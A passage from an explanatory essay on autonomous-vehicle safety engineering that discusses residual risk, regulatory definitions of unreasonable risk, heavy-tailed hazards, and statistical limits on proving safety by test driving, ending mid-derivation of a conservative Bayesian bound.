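# Safety as a process rather than a goal: can the residual risk of autonomous vehicles be bounded or certified?

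## What is residual risk, and what would it mean to bound or certify it?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have applied all their safety measures. Every vehicle has some. For cars with human drivers, a long record of crash statistics shows roughly how large it is. A driverless car has a much shorter record, encounters situations its developers did not foresee, and runs software that is partly trained on data rather than written as rules. Engineers, statisticians and regulators disagree about whether anyone can reliably quantify its residual risk, and about what an official approval means if nobody can.

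### The system and the conditions it drives in

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that, while engaged, perform the whole driving task without a human driver, including steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, choosing lanes and signalling. Most of the industry uses a scale of driving automation from level 0 to level 5, published by the engineering society SAE International. *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2022), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, applies the term to levels 3 to 5. Below level 3, a human has to watch the road all the time.

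Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers designed it to operate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes weather, geography, time of day and features of the road and traffic among these conditions. ODDs vary widely in size. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's first level 3 system, which drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A robotaxi's ODD may include most of a city, day and night. A risk figure applies only to the ODD it describes, since software that is very safe in a motorway jam could be dangerous outside a school.

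A human operator keeps most machines within their limits, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that an ADS by default has to do this itself, and has to respond safely when an unforeseen event such as sudden fog puts the vehicle outside its ODD mid-journey. Failures at either task add to the residual risk.

In an ADS, perception software turns sensor signals into a picture of the surroundings, planning software works out a path and a speed, and control software moves the steering, brakes and motor. Engineers write some of this software to a specification, as they do for a brake controller. But nobody can fully specify what pedestrians look like, so engineers train a neural network on examples, and some developers train the planning software too. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI in road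 vehicles, defines an AI model as one that makes inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) adopt that definition in *What's Really Different with AI?* They point out that such a model can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, too many for an engineer to trace why an input led to an output, and that a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal.

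Werling and colleagues give the example of an ordinary requirement that the ADS detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre along the road. No current perception system meets that requirement with certainty, and extensive testing will always find violations. Engineers can make the violations rarer, but they cannot eliminate them by fixing each one as a bug.

The network does not keep learning while it drives. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a document on AI in automotive safety systems requires makers to treat a retrained system as a new version and to verify, validate and assess it again. A figure for residual risk therefore applies only to one version of the software and one ODD.

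### Risk and what is left of it

The usual technical definition, which Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, take from the international guide for writers of safety standards, makes risk the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The probability has parts. A pedestrian has to be near the vehicle, the vehicle has to do something wrong such as braking too late, and nobody must manage to avert the collision. With invented figures:

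If a vehicle encounters a pedestrian in its lane once per 1,000 hours, brakes late in one of every 10,000 such encounters, and injures someone in half of those late brakings, then the expected rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, or one injury per 20 million hours.

An estimate of residual risk can account for severity either by counting minor injuries, serious injuries and deaths separately, or by weighting them and adding them into one figure for expected harm.

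The sum covers a single hazard scenario, meaning a described traffic situation in which a wrong action by the vehicle could cause harm. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) distinguish the risk in one scenario from the average risk that a system poses to society, such as its rate of fatal accidents. To calculate that average, an engineer has to add up the risk from every scenario that occurs in the ODD, including scenarios nobody has thought of, which are the source of much of the dispute over residual risk.

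ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures". If a second sensor in the example reduces late braking from one encounter in 10,000 to one in 100,000, the residual risk of that scenario falls to 5 × 10⁻⁹ injuries per hour. The calculation is rarely this simple, because a safety measure can also cause harm. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes in residual risk both the cases where a safety function fails to act and the cases where it acts wrongly. For example, automatic emergency braking can fail to brake for a pedestrian, but it can also brake hard when nothing is there and cause a rear-end collision.

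More safety measures will not reduce residual risk to zero because, as Nolte, Brettin and colleagues argue, developers cannot foresee every scenario on an open road, and a vehicle cautious enough to avoid every danger would no longer provide transport. Even a robotaxi that stops because it cannot handle a situation safely may block the road for a fire engine. Koopman and Widen cite reports from San Francisco's emergency services of at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work.

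### What makes a risk unreasonable

Since some risk always remains, automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This is a value judgement, so two engineers could agree that a vehicle will kill one person in ten million hours of driving and still disagree about whether it is safe. Salem and colleagues note that ISO 26262 states no explicit risk acceptance criterion, that is, no level of risk or comparison that a system must meet.

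Legislators have mostly replaced the moral phrase with a comparison. In EU law a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March 2026, left that definition alone. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers level 3 systems, compares the ADS with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 asks for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The choice matters. Actual traffic includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so an ADS could beat the average and still fall short of a careful driver. The comparison makes the judgement easier to apply, but somebody still had to choose whom to compare the machine with, and which harms to count. (The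 criterion that the vehicle should cause less harm than human drivers would in comparable driving goes by the name of positive risk balance.)

A footnote in the EU rules gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing an ADS to market. The manufacturer sets the actual criteria and may use other metrics if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

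Koopman and Widen write that the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, instead looks for a defect that poses an "unreasonable risk to safety", typically one it can link to a pattern of crashes or other losses. Historically, it has not compared a vehicle's overall harm with that of human drivers, so a fleet could have fewer crashes than human drivers and still have a defect that calls for a recall.

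### Chance and ignorance

An engineer estimating residual risk faces two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation in the world, such as whether a pedestrian will step into the lane on the next trip. More data can show how often this happens, but will not make it less frequent or show when it will happen next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. For example, a developer who has tested a camera on ten thousand pedestrians knows much more about how often it misses them than one who has tested it on ten.

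Werling and colleagues work through an example with both. They imagine three sensors and 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, in which the first sensor misses nobody. Whether it misses a future pedestrian is a matter of chance, and its miss rate is unknown. Their Bayesian calculation gives a predicted miss probability of 1 in 1,002 rather than zero. A simple rule that starts by assuming every rate is equally likely gives the same answer: divide the number of misses plus one by the number of encounters plus two.

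They consider the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty useful but not crucial, since probability theory can include both in an estimate of risk. That works for a sensor with a test record, but less obviously for a traffic situation that no developer has imagined, because there is no sample of it to count. Nolte, Salem and colleagues, building on work by the safety researchers Burton and Herd, hold that engineers can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminate it, and that it ends up as residual risk. Whether engineers can also quantify that risk is more contested.

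### Zero, estimated, bounded, certified

Someone who calls a driverless car safe may be making any of four claims, none of which guarantees the next: that its risk is zero, that someone has estimated the risk, that someone has bounded it, or that an authority has certified the vehicle.

Whether a car's risk is zero does not depend on anyone having estimated it. A driverless car locked in a garage with its battery removed has no driving risk. No car in traffic has zero risk, though lawmakers sometimes write as if one could. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues found passages in Germany's implementing rules that require the authority to revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, that would prohibit automated vehicles altogether, but elsewhere the same rules accept the general risk that is typical of local traffic.

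An estimate is a best figure for the risk, and it can be given without saying how far off it might be. A simulation may give an estimate of one injury in 20 million hours even if nobody has checked whether its simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. Even an estimate based on good data can be too low. The sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters has an estimated miss rate of about 1 in 1,000, but the same calculation leaves a 37 per cent chance that the true rate is higher.

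To bound a risk is to claim, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions, that the true risk does not exceed some value. For that sensor, the data support the claim that the miss rate is below about 3 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. To claim less than 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the developers would need about 3,000 encounters without a miss. The bound also depends on its assumptions. If the developers collected every encounter on dry days, the bound does not cover rain at night, and if they retrain the network, it no longer applies to the system on the road.

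Certification is a formal declaration, by an authority, an assessor or the manufacturer, that a vehicle meets stated requirements. A developer could have an excellent bound on residual risk and still get no certificate, because in Europe legislators must first create a route to approval. Since 2022 the EU has approved driverless vehicles under a small-series scheme that limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026 the Commission began to lift that limit, but only for automated valet parking. A robotaxi maker would still have to wait for the limit to be lifted, even if it had better evidence than the maker of any parking system.

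The reverse case, a certificate without a bound, is more important. Under the EU rules, the approval authority examines the manufacturer's documents, audits its safety management and runs spot checks and tests. If the results satisfy the authority, the residual risk is "deemed to be acceptable" for the vehicle's entry into service, and the manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. The rules do not require anyone to state a risk figure with a confidence level. The UN's new regulations take a similar approach. According to the session reports published with GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that they rely more on audited procedures, a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail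 tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which Koopman and Widen note deal mainly with conventional safety features, not automated driving. An American driverless car can therefore be validly certified without anyone stating how often its driving will injure someone.

No car in traffic can be free of risk, but the risk that remains can be estimated, as BMW's developers did for their level 3 system before its release. It is unclear whether anyone can bound the residual risk of an ADS at levels as low as one death in ten million hours, using assumptions that an outsider could check. If nobody can, it is also unclear what a certificate establishes about that risk. One school of safety engineering holds that the calculation is impossible for learned software in an open world, so safety can only be pursued through repeated evaluation and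 correction.

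## Why do some engineers hold that residual risk cannot be calculated?

The case against calculating residual risk has no single author. Engineers in York, Munich, Braunschweig and Pittsburgh have each argued for parts of it, often on the way to some other point. Together the parts make an argument with five premises, and "the process argument" is a convenient name for it:

1. The road is an open context: nobody can list in advance every situation that a vehicle will encounter.
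2. Hazards that are individually very rare are so numerous that together they make up a large part of the risk (a heavy tail).
3. Learned components have no complete specification, so nobody can verify them against one.
4. Some dangerous behaviour emerges only when the vehicle interacts with other road users, operators and institutions, and an analysis of the vehicle's parts will not reveal it.
5. Both the vehicle and the world change after release.

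Therefore nobody can calculate the residual risk of an ADS. Its makers can only pursue safety by repeatedly evaluating and correcting the system, never show once and for all that it is safe.

The premises have good support. The conclusion goes further than most of the engineers who supplied them.

### Situations that nobody listed

Adding up risk scenario by scenario requires a list of scenarios. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, compiled lists of what a developer has to consider, from features of the ODD to manoeuvres and faults, and warned that any such list is unlikely to be complete. One reason is that just thirty yes-or-no features, such as a wet road, low sun or a child on the pavement, allow more than a billion combinations.

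Some of those combinations change what the vehicle ought to do, even when every object in them is ordinary. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a portable sign, the vehicle should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include both of these scenes.

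In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023), two researchers at Bosch, add ontological uncertainty to the aleatoric and epistemic kinds. It arises when the developers' model lacks something relevant and the developers do not know it. In their example, observers believe that their universe contains two planets. They record positions for years and their estimates keep improving, until a third planet disturbs the orbits and makes the whole model wrong. Similarly, more test encounters with pedestrians will reveal nothing about a hazard that nobody put in the test plan. Gansch and Adee conclude that, for a vehicle in an open context, ontological uncertainty "can never be completely disregarded".

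Engineer Markus Maurer's group at the Technical University of Braunschweig calls the part of the risk that engineers can never eliminate "inherent risk". In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a talk Maurer gave in 2023. They reason that the requirements for a complex system in an open world are necessarily incomplete, so its verification and validation are too.

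A risk can be inherent and still be calculable, however. Inherent risk rules out what Nolte and colleagues, from the same group, call an absolute notion of safety, but not a relative one, which tolerates a sufficiently low risk. Braun and colleagues also separate the risk of a single event from aggregated risk, which covers a longer period and a wider area. They hold that an open context requires aggregated risk because nobody can foresee every event. Salem and colleagues, also in Braunschweig, compare the risk of a vehicle's specified behaviour with an acceptance criterion.

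### The heavy tail

The hazards missing from an incomplete list may together pose more than a negligible risk. Koopman (2018) shows why in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, using two imaginary vehicles that each encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles.

One vehicle has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. The other vehicle has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same billion miles reveals only about 1 per cent of them. If the developers fix every surprise they saw, the vehicle will go 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

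Real traffic presumably contains both sorts of hazard. As an invented example, suppose that a vehicle starts with 10 common hazards, 1,000 uncommon ones and a million rare ones, and that its developers perfectly fix each hazard the first time they see it. The last three columns give dangerous events per million miles.

| Hazards | How often each occurs | At the start | After 1 billion test miles | After 3 billion test miles |
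|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 common | once per million miles | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 uncommon | once per billion miles | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 rare | once per trillion miles | 1 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| All | | 12 | 1.37 | 1.05 |

The first billion miles of testing remove almost nine-tenths of the risk, but the next two billion remove less than a quarter of what is left. By then, about 95 per cent of the remaining risk comes from hazards that the testers have almost no chance of encountering, even though they have fixed every hazard they found.

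How heavy the real tail is remains an empirical question. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one of his 2018 slides. He is more confident in his more recent essay on edge cases, where he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and realised that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He writes that they now rely on remote staff whom a vehicle contacts when it is unsure. This shows that current vehicles cannot handle some situations alone, but it does not prove that the tail is heavy, because a vehicle with a few hundred moderately common problems would also need remote help.

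Test logs would be better evidence. If the tail is heavy, most kinds of surprise in the log will have occurred exactly once. Over a billion miles, Koopman's vehicle with 100 possible surprises would probably have no one-off surprises, while about 99 per cent of the surprises in the other vehicle's log would be one-offs. The Good–Turing estimator, a standard statistical method, uses the number of one-offs to estimate how often unseen kinds will occur. So a developer can estimate how much risk lies in unseen hazards without knowing what they are. The method's weakness is that the estimate depends on how someone sorts surprises into kinds. For example, two near-misses with cyclists in the rain may count as one kind or two.

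### What learning adds

Driving as a whole, like pedestrian recognition, lacks a complete specification. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification contains a "semantic gap". People want a car to drive considerately past a school, for example, but a specification has to translate "considerately" into speeds and distances for every case.

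Burton and McDermid argue that an incomplete specification leaves it unclear what counts as safe behaviour. Sensors and learned components add unpredictability, especially when they receive unfamiliar inputs. Both problems lead to what the two authors call assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the argument for the system's safety is complete and valid, and will stay valid. Burton and McDermid still want developers to reach a tolerable level of residual risk, and to be open about how well they can measure and bound the uncertainties behind it.

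Koopman's 2018 slides describe one way to contain a learned component. A "doer", which may be a neural network, proposes the vehicle's actions, and a simpler "checker", made of conventional software, blocks any action outside a safe envelope. Engineers then need to verify only the checker. This works well for planning and control but less well for perception, because a checker can stop a car from driving into a pedestrian only if it has the pedestrian's location, which usually comes from another neural network.

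In a later presentation, Koopman summarized the general worry by saying that machine learning "breaks the Vee", or V-model, the traditional engineering process in which every level of specification has a matching level of tests. Nolte and colleagues respond in *What's Really Different with AI?* They accept that learning causes difficulties of its own, but argue that much of what engineers blame on AI comes from the open context and would affect any automated vehicle.

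In their example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car follows its lane too fast to brake in time because its developers never specified that parked vehicles create hidden areas where people may be standing. A planner made entirely of hand-written rules would have the same flaw. With a neural network, the omission becomes a gap in the training data, which developers fix by including scenes with labelled hidden areas.

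Their reply does not reduce the uncertainty. If they are right, the open-context premise would still apply in full to a developer who replaced every neural network with readable code, and better analysis of the ODD would improve safety more than better explanations of what a network is doing. This seems correct for hazards that nobody anticipated, but it is less convincing for well-known hazards such as pedestrians, some of whom the network still misses.

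Engineers can also infer less about neighbouring cases from a test of a neural network than from a test of conventional software. When they test a conventional controller at 30 and at 50 km/h, they can check in the code that nothing special happens at 40. They cannot check this by reading a network. They also have to argue that the training data covers the ODD, a step that conventional software does not require. And there is no settled method for calculating the safety of the whole vehicle from a network's score on a test set.

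Correcting a learned system may also be hard. Burton and McDermid limited their 2023 proposals to networks with specific tasks and excluded end-to-end learning, in which one network covers the whole path from sensor data to driving commands. Some developers have since moved towards end-to-end learning. Koopman suspects that it makes unwanted behaviour harder to remove, and cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its robotaxis to stop for school buses. He presents this explanation as speculation, and a single case is weak evidence. But the process argument relies on correction, so any evidence that retraining fails weakens its conclusion, even though it supports the argument's premise about learning.

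### Traffic, institutions and change

A vehicle can cause harm even when none of its parts is faulty. *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) defines a complex system as one whose behaviour nobody would predict from knowledge of its parts and their interactions alone. Stop-and-go traffic on a motorway is an example, because a jam forms even though every car works.

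They found a more worrying example in British motorway rules. In 2021, drivers had to leave a lane when a red X appeared above it. The regulations for automated lane-keeping systems did not mention such signs or require the vehicle to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore comply with these regulations and still continue down a closed lane.

Koopman and Widen describe how robotaxis in San Francisco came to a standstill together, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. Few engineers analysing the hazards of a single vehicle would have thought of this. Koopman and Widen think a vehicle's safety team lacks the resources to fully analyse hazards at this level. They prefer simple rules of behaviour, such as leaving the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk the software estimates.

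But some emergent problems can be foreseen. Burton and colleagues discovered the conflict over the red X by reading two sets of rules side by side, before the vehicles were on the road. Behaviour that depends on people's reactions is harder to foresee. Pedestrians may learn that driverless cars always yield and start to step out in front of them, and no one can tell from reading the rules how many will do so.

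Such reactions are also one way the world changes after release. New kinds of vehicle appear, as electric scooters did, and cities redesign their streets. The fleet changes too, as developers update the software and operators expand into new cities. Koopman and Widen regard gaps in a released vehicle's requirements as inevitable, so they want the definition of safety engineering to cover a system's whole life, with feedback from the field.

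### Is safety a process?

The most explicit statement that safety is a process comes from outside the car industry. James Reason, a psychologist who studied how organisations cause accidents, wrote that "the process – the continuous striving toward system reform – is the product" (quoted in *James Reason's 12 Principles of Error Management*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). Reason still used measurement, and *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) opens by comparing the world's airlines. In 1995 a passenger's risk ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airline to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42, although the airlines flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. Reason attributes most of the difference to safety culture. The figures alone do not prove this, but without them he would have had a much weaker case that continuous effort improves safety.

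Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is a more natural ally of the process argument. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* has a section on the limitations of probabilistic risk assessment. She argues that accidents come from inadequate control of hazards by a whole organisation and its surroundings, not from a chain of failing components. In *Safety-III*, she still sets a goal, freedom from losses that the people affected find unacceptable, but she places little emphasis on probability. She also warns that people take a period without accidents as a sign that risk has fallen, when only their perception of it has changed. She is right that such a period does not itself lower the risk, but a long one is still evidence of safety, because a dangerous vehicle would be unlikely to produce it. Her stronger point is that a clean record covers only the conditions that have already occurred.

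Koopman and Widen define safety as satisfying a set of constraints, which may include a limit on total risk. They ask what people would think of a technology that halved all road deaths but doubled the number of pedestrians killed. They are objecting to reliance on a total, which is different from claiming that it cannot be calculated. A blog post from the University of York similarly rejects "some arbitrary statistic" as the overall goal and calls for a structured, convincing argument that includes statistics as part of the evidence. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), from Braunschweig, proposes that developers start this argument alongside the design and maintain it for as long as the vehicle operates. The purpose of the argument is still to show that the residual risk is reasonable.

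None of these engineers treats repetition as a substitute for a goal. Repetition is also compatible with calculation. Werling and colleagues report that at BMW the estimated risk fell over successive rounds of analysis, but occasionally rose when better data replaced an assumption.

The process argument's own premises also imply that repeated correction is slow to remove rare hazards. In the table above, two billion extra miles of finding and fixing problems left these hazards almost untouched. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which introduces a position paper by Koopman, warns that a heavy tail could make acceptable safety unreachable for developers who simply drive, fail and fix. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, says more bluntly that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative improvement".

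That is too strong, because one improvement can reduce many hazards at once. Suppose the vehicle in the table slowed down whenever its uncertainty was high, and this averted half of the rare events. The rate would fall by 0.5 per million miles, while individual fixes over two billion extra miles lowered it by only about 0.3. Burton and colleagues call the ability to absorb unforeseen events resilience, as distinct from robustness against foreseen ones. But the vehicle has to detect its own uncertainty, and Koopman observes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it has not been trained for.

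### Which figures the premises rule out

The dispute is about whether the residual risk of a driverless car can be bounded. Nobody will ever have an exact figure for that risk, and nobody has one for human drivers either, but people make decisions every day using crash statistics, which give estimates with a margin of error.

The two basic ways to bound residual risk are to add up the risk of every scenario and to count harmful events over a large amount of driving, whatever their cause. The open context and the heavy tail seriously hinder the first method, because an unknown number of scenarios are missing from the sum, but they hinder counting much less. Life insurers calculated death rates long before doctors understood most diseases. Koopman's vehicle with 100,000 possible surprises would encounter about 1,000 of them in a billion miles. That is enough to place the true rate within roughly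 6 per cent of the observed one, with 95 per cent confidence, even though the testers would have seen only one in a hundred of the possible surprises.

Without a specification, no one can prove that a network will respond correctly to every input, but developers can still measure how often it fails. For example, they can put a bound on how often a camera misses pedestrians without specifying what a pedestrian looks like.

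Because of emergent behaviour, a risk bound that is sound for a small fleet may be worthless for one a hundred times larger. Counting crashes predicts risk only if future driving resembles the driving in the sample, and observing ten cars cannot show what happens when a thousand lose their phone connection at once. The usual calculation also assumes that crashes are independent, which would be badly wrong if one faulty update reached every vehicle overnight.

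An autonomous vehicle's software and the roads it drives on change after release, so no bound on its residual risk can be permanent. Developers may still have an excellent bound for one version of the software on the roads as they were at the time. After an update, they need new evidence or a good argument that the old evidence still applies.

No single premise excludes every bound, but together they leave developers without enough information for either method of calculating one. Adding up the risks of individual scenarios requires a complete list of scenarios, which nobody has. Counting crashes requires a great deal of driving by the same software in similar conditions, and a company that updates its software every six weeks has only six weeks of driving with each version. In that time, a large fleet may collect enough driving to estimate the rate of minor collisions, which are fairly common,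 but probably not the rate of deaths, which is near one in ten million hours.

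## How much could test driving alone prove?

Aircraft engineers had to deal with very rare failures long before driverless cars existed. The requirement they quoted most often for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, not counting software faults. In 1993, as software was taking over flight controls, two papers concluded that testing could not show that a program was that reliable.

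### Ultra-high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, assumed that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the assessor begins with no opinion about that rate. If the program runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it survives a further time t is then t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of surviving another billion. For an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

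An assessor who already thinks highly of the program needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that opinion. In one example, the assessor wants to be 50 per cent confident that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor must already be 46 per cent confident before the test, which adds the other four percentage points.

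*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, calculates how long testers would wait to see one failure of a program that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. The wait would average 1.14 million years with one copy running, and 114 years with ten thousand copies running at once.

Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment, in which the failure rate had fallen with each bug removed, and extended the trend to the rate an airliner needs. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. It takes so long because frequent faults show up early and those that remain are rare, which also explains Koopman's heavy tail. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some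 large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can put a limit on how much worse it might make the program. The only way they saw to rule this out was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

Cars are on the borderline of what Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliability", meaning failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The EU's indicative criterion for automated vehicles is exactly 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. American traffic in 2013 killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 25 miles per hour. As targets, these rates are between 100 and 300 times less demanding than the airliner's, and a developer can run thousands of cars at once. The 1993 results therefore do not settle how much testing alone could prove about cars.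 Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their basic message but objected to readers who had taken it to set a fixed numerical limit. What testing can support depends on the system, the other evidence about it, and how much testing the developer can afford.

### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Driving to Safety*. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

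Suppose that a car is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. The probability that it gets through one mile without a death is 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To get the probability for n miles, multiply this number by itself n times, which gives very nearly e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n). The testers want n to be so large that a car this dangerous would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n) = 0.05

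n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, this is the distance in which three people would die, on average, at the human rate.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety in this way before they release a vehicle. Fleets have grown since, and 3,000 cars driving as hard would need only five months. But a fleet of 3,000 is hardly a test any more. It shares the road with the public, and if it is no safer than human drivers, about three people will have died by the end. (Some statisticians therefore propose releasing vehicles in stages, with the early evidence coming from a small fleet.)

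The test is also hard to pass. A vehicle twice as safe as human drivers has a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a vehicle ten times as safe will still fail about one time in four. After one death the testers can keep driving, but by Kalra and Paddock's formula for tests with failures, they would then need about 435 million miles in total.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a vehicle's rate, or to show that it is better than the human rate by a given margin. The results below are all at 95 per cent confidence.

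| What the testers want to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 per cent, if it is near the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20 per cent lower (80 per cent chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

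To measure a rate to within 20 per cent, testers must observe about 96 events, however long that takes. If the vehicle is only 5 per cent better than human drivers, the required distance rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. But a large fleet can cover most of the distances required for injury and crash rates in months. A developer can infer the death rate from the crash rate only by assuming that the vehicle's crashes are about as deadly as those of human drivers.

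### What the figure assumes

The formula treats every mile as having the same small risk, independent of every other mile. This is reasonable for a finished vehicle driven in the conditions its makers tested it in, but much less reasonable for the fleets that developers actually run.

Testing on representative roads matters most. A hypothetical vehicle is ten times safer than human drivers on dry roads but twenty times more dangerous than the human average on snow, which will make up 5 per cent of its driving in service. Overall, it will kill about 10 per cent more people than human drivers would. If its developers test it only on dry roads, it has a 74 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. That result would give them the full statistical bound on its death rate on dry roads, but no bound on its death rate in the service they plan to offer.

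The human benchmark is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock treat 1.09 as a known constant, though they admit that it isn't one. In 1994 the American rate was 1.73. The figure also includes motorcyclists, who die at about twenty times the overall rate. Without them the human rate would be lower, so it would take more miles to show that a driverless car matches it. The figure also covers all American roads, whereas most driverless cars have a limited ODD. If human drivers in that ODD have half the national death rate, the required distance doubles from 275 million miles to 550 million.

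In classical statistics, "95 per cent confidence" means that a car more dangerous than human drivers would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. It does not mean that the car has a 95 per cent chance of being at least as safe as human drivers. Suppose 100 companies each submit a design. Ten of the designs are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the other 90 are very slightly more dangerous. After 275 million miles each, nearly all of the ten good designs have a clean record, but so do four or five of the 90 bad ones, so about a third of the designs that pass are bad. If 90 designs had been good and ten bad, fewer than one in a hundred of those that passed would be bad.

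The cars drove the same distance in both cases, but the regulator had more reason to trust the design before the test in one case than in the other. Bayesian statistics includes this difference, which classical confidence leaves out, as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible death rates. The test results then update the prior to a posterior.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can honestly write down a complete prior, with a probability for every possible death rate, so they tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve. When the data contain few deaths or none, the answer depends heavily on that choice. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only the beliefs the assessor can justify and assumes the worst about everything else.

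1. The assessor names an engineering goal, ε, which is the death rate that the developers were trying to achieve. In the main example it is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundred times better than human drivers.
2. The assessor states a prior confidence, θ, that the vehicle meets the goal. This could be 90 per cent.
3. The assessor sets a floor, a rate that no vehicle could beat even with perfect software, because tyres burst and engines fail. The example uses 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.
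4. Infinitely many complete priors fit these statements. For each of them, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior probability that the true rate is no higher than some claimed bound, p. The assessor may claim only the lowest of these probabilities.

Theorem 1 in the paper identifies the prior that gives the lowest probability. It puts all the probability on just two rates. If nobody has died in the test, a share θ sits exactly at the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ sits a hair above the claimed bound. This is the least helpful arrangement, because it makes good and bad vehicles as hard as possible to tell apart. The good vehicle is only just good enough, so a clean record is slightly less likely than it might have been. The bad vehicle is only just too dangerous, so it has the best chance a bad vehicle can have of a clean record. After n miles without a death, the guaranteed confidence in the bound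 is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

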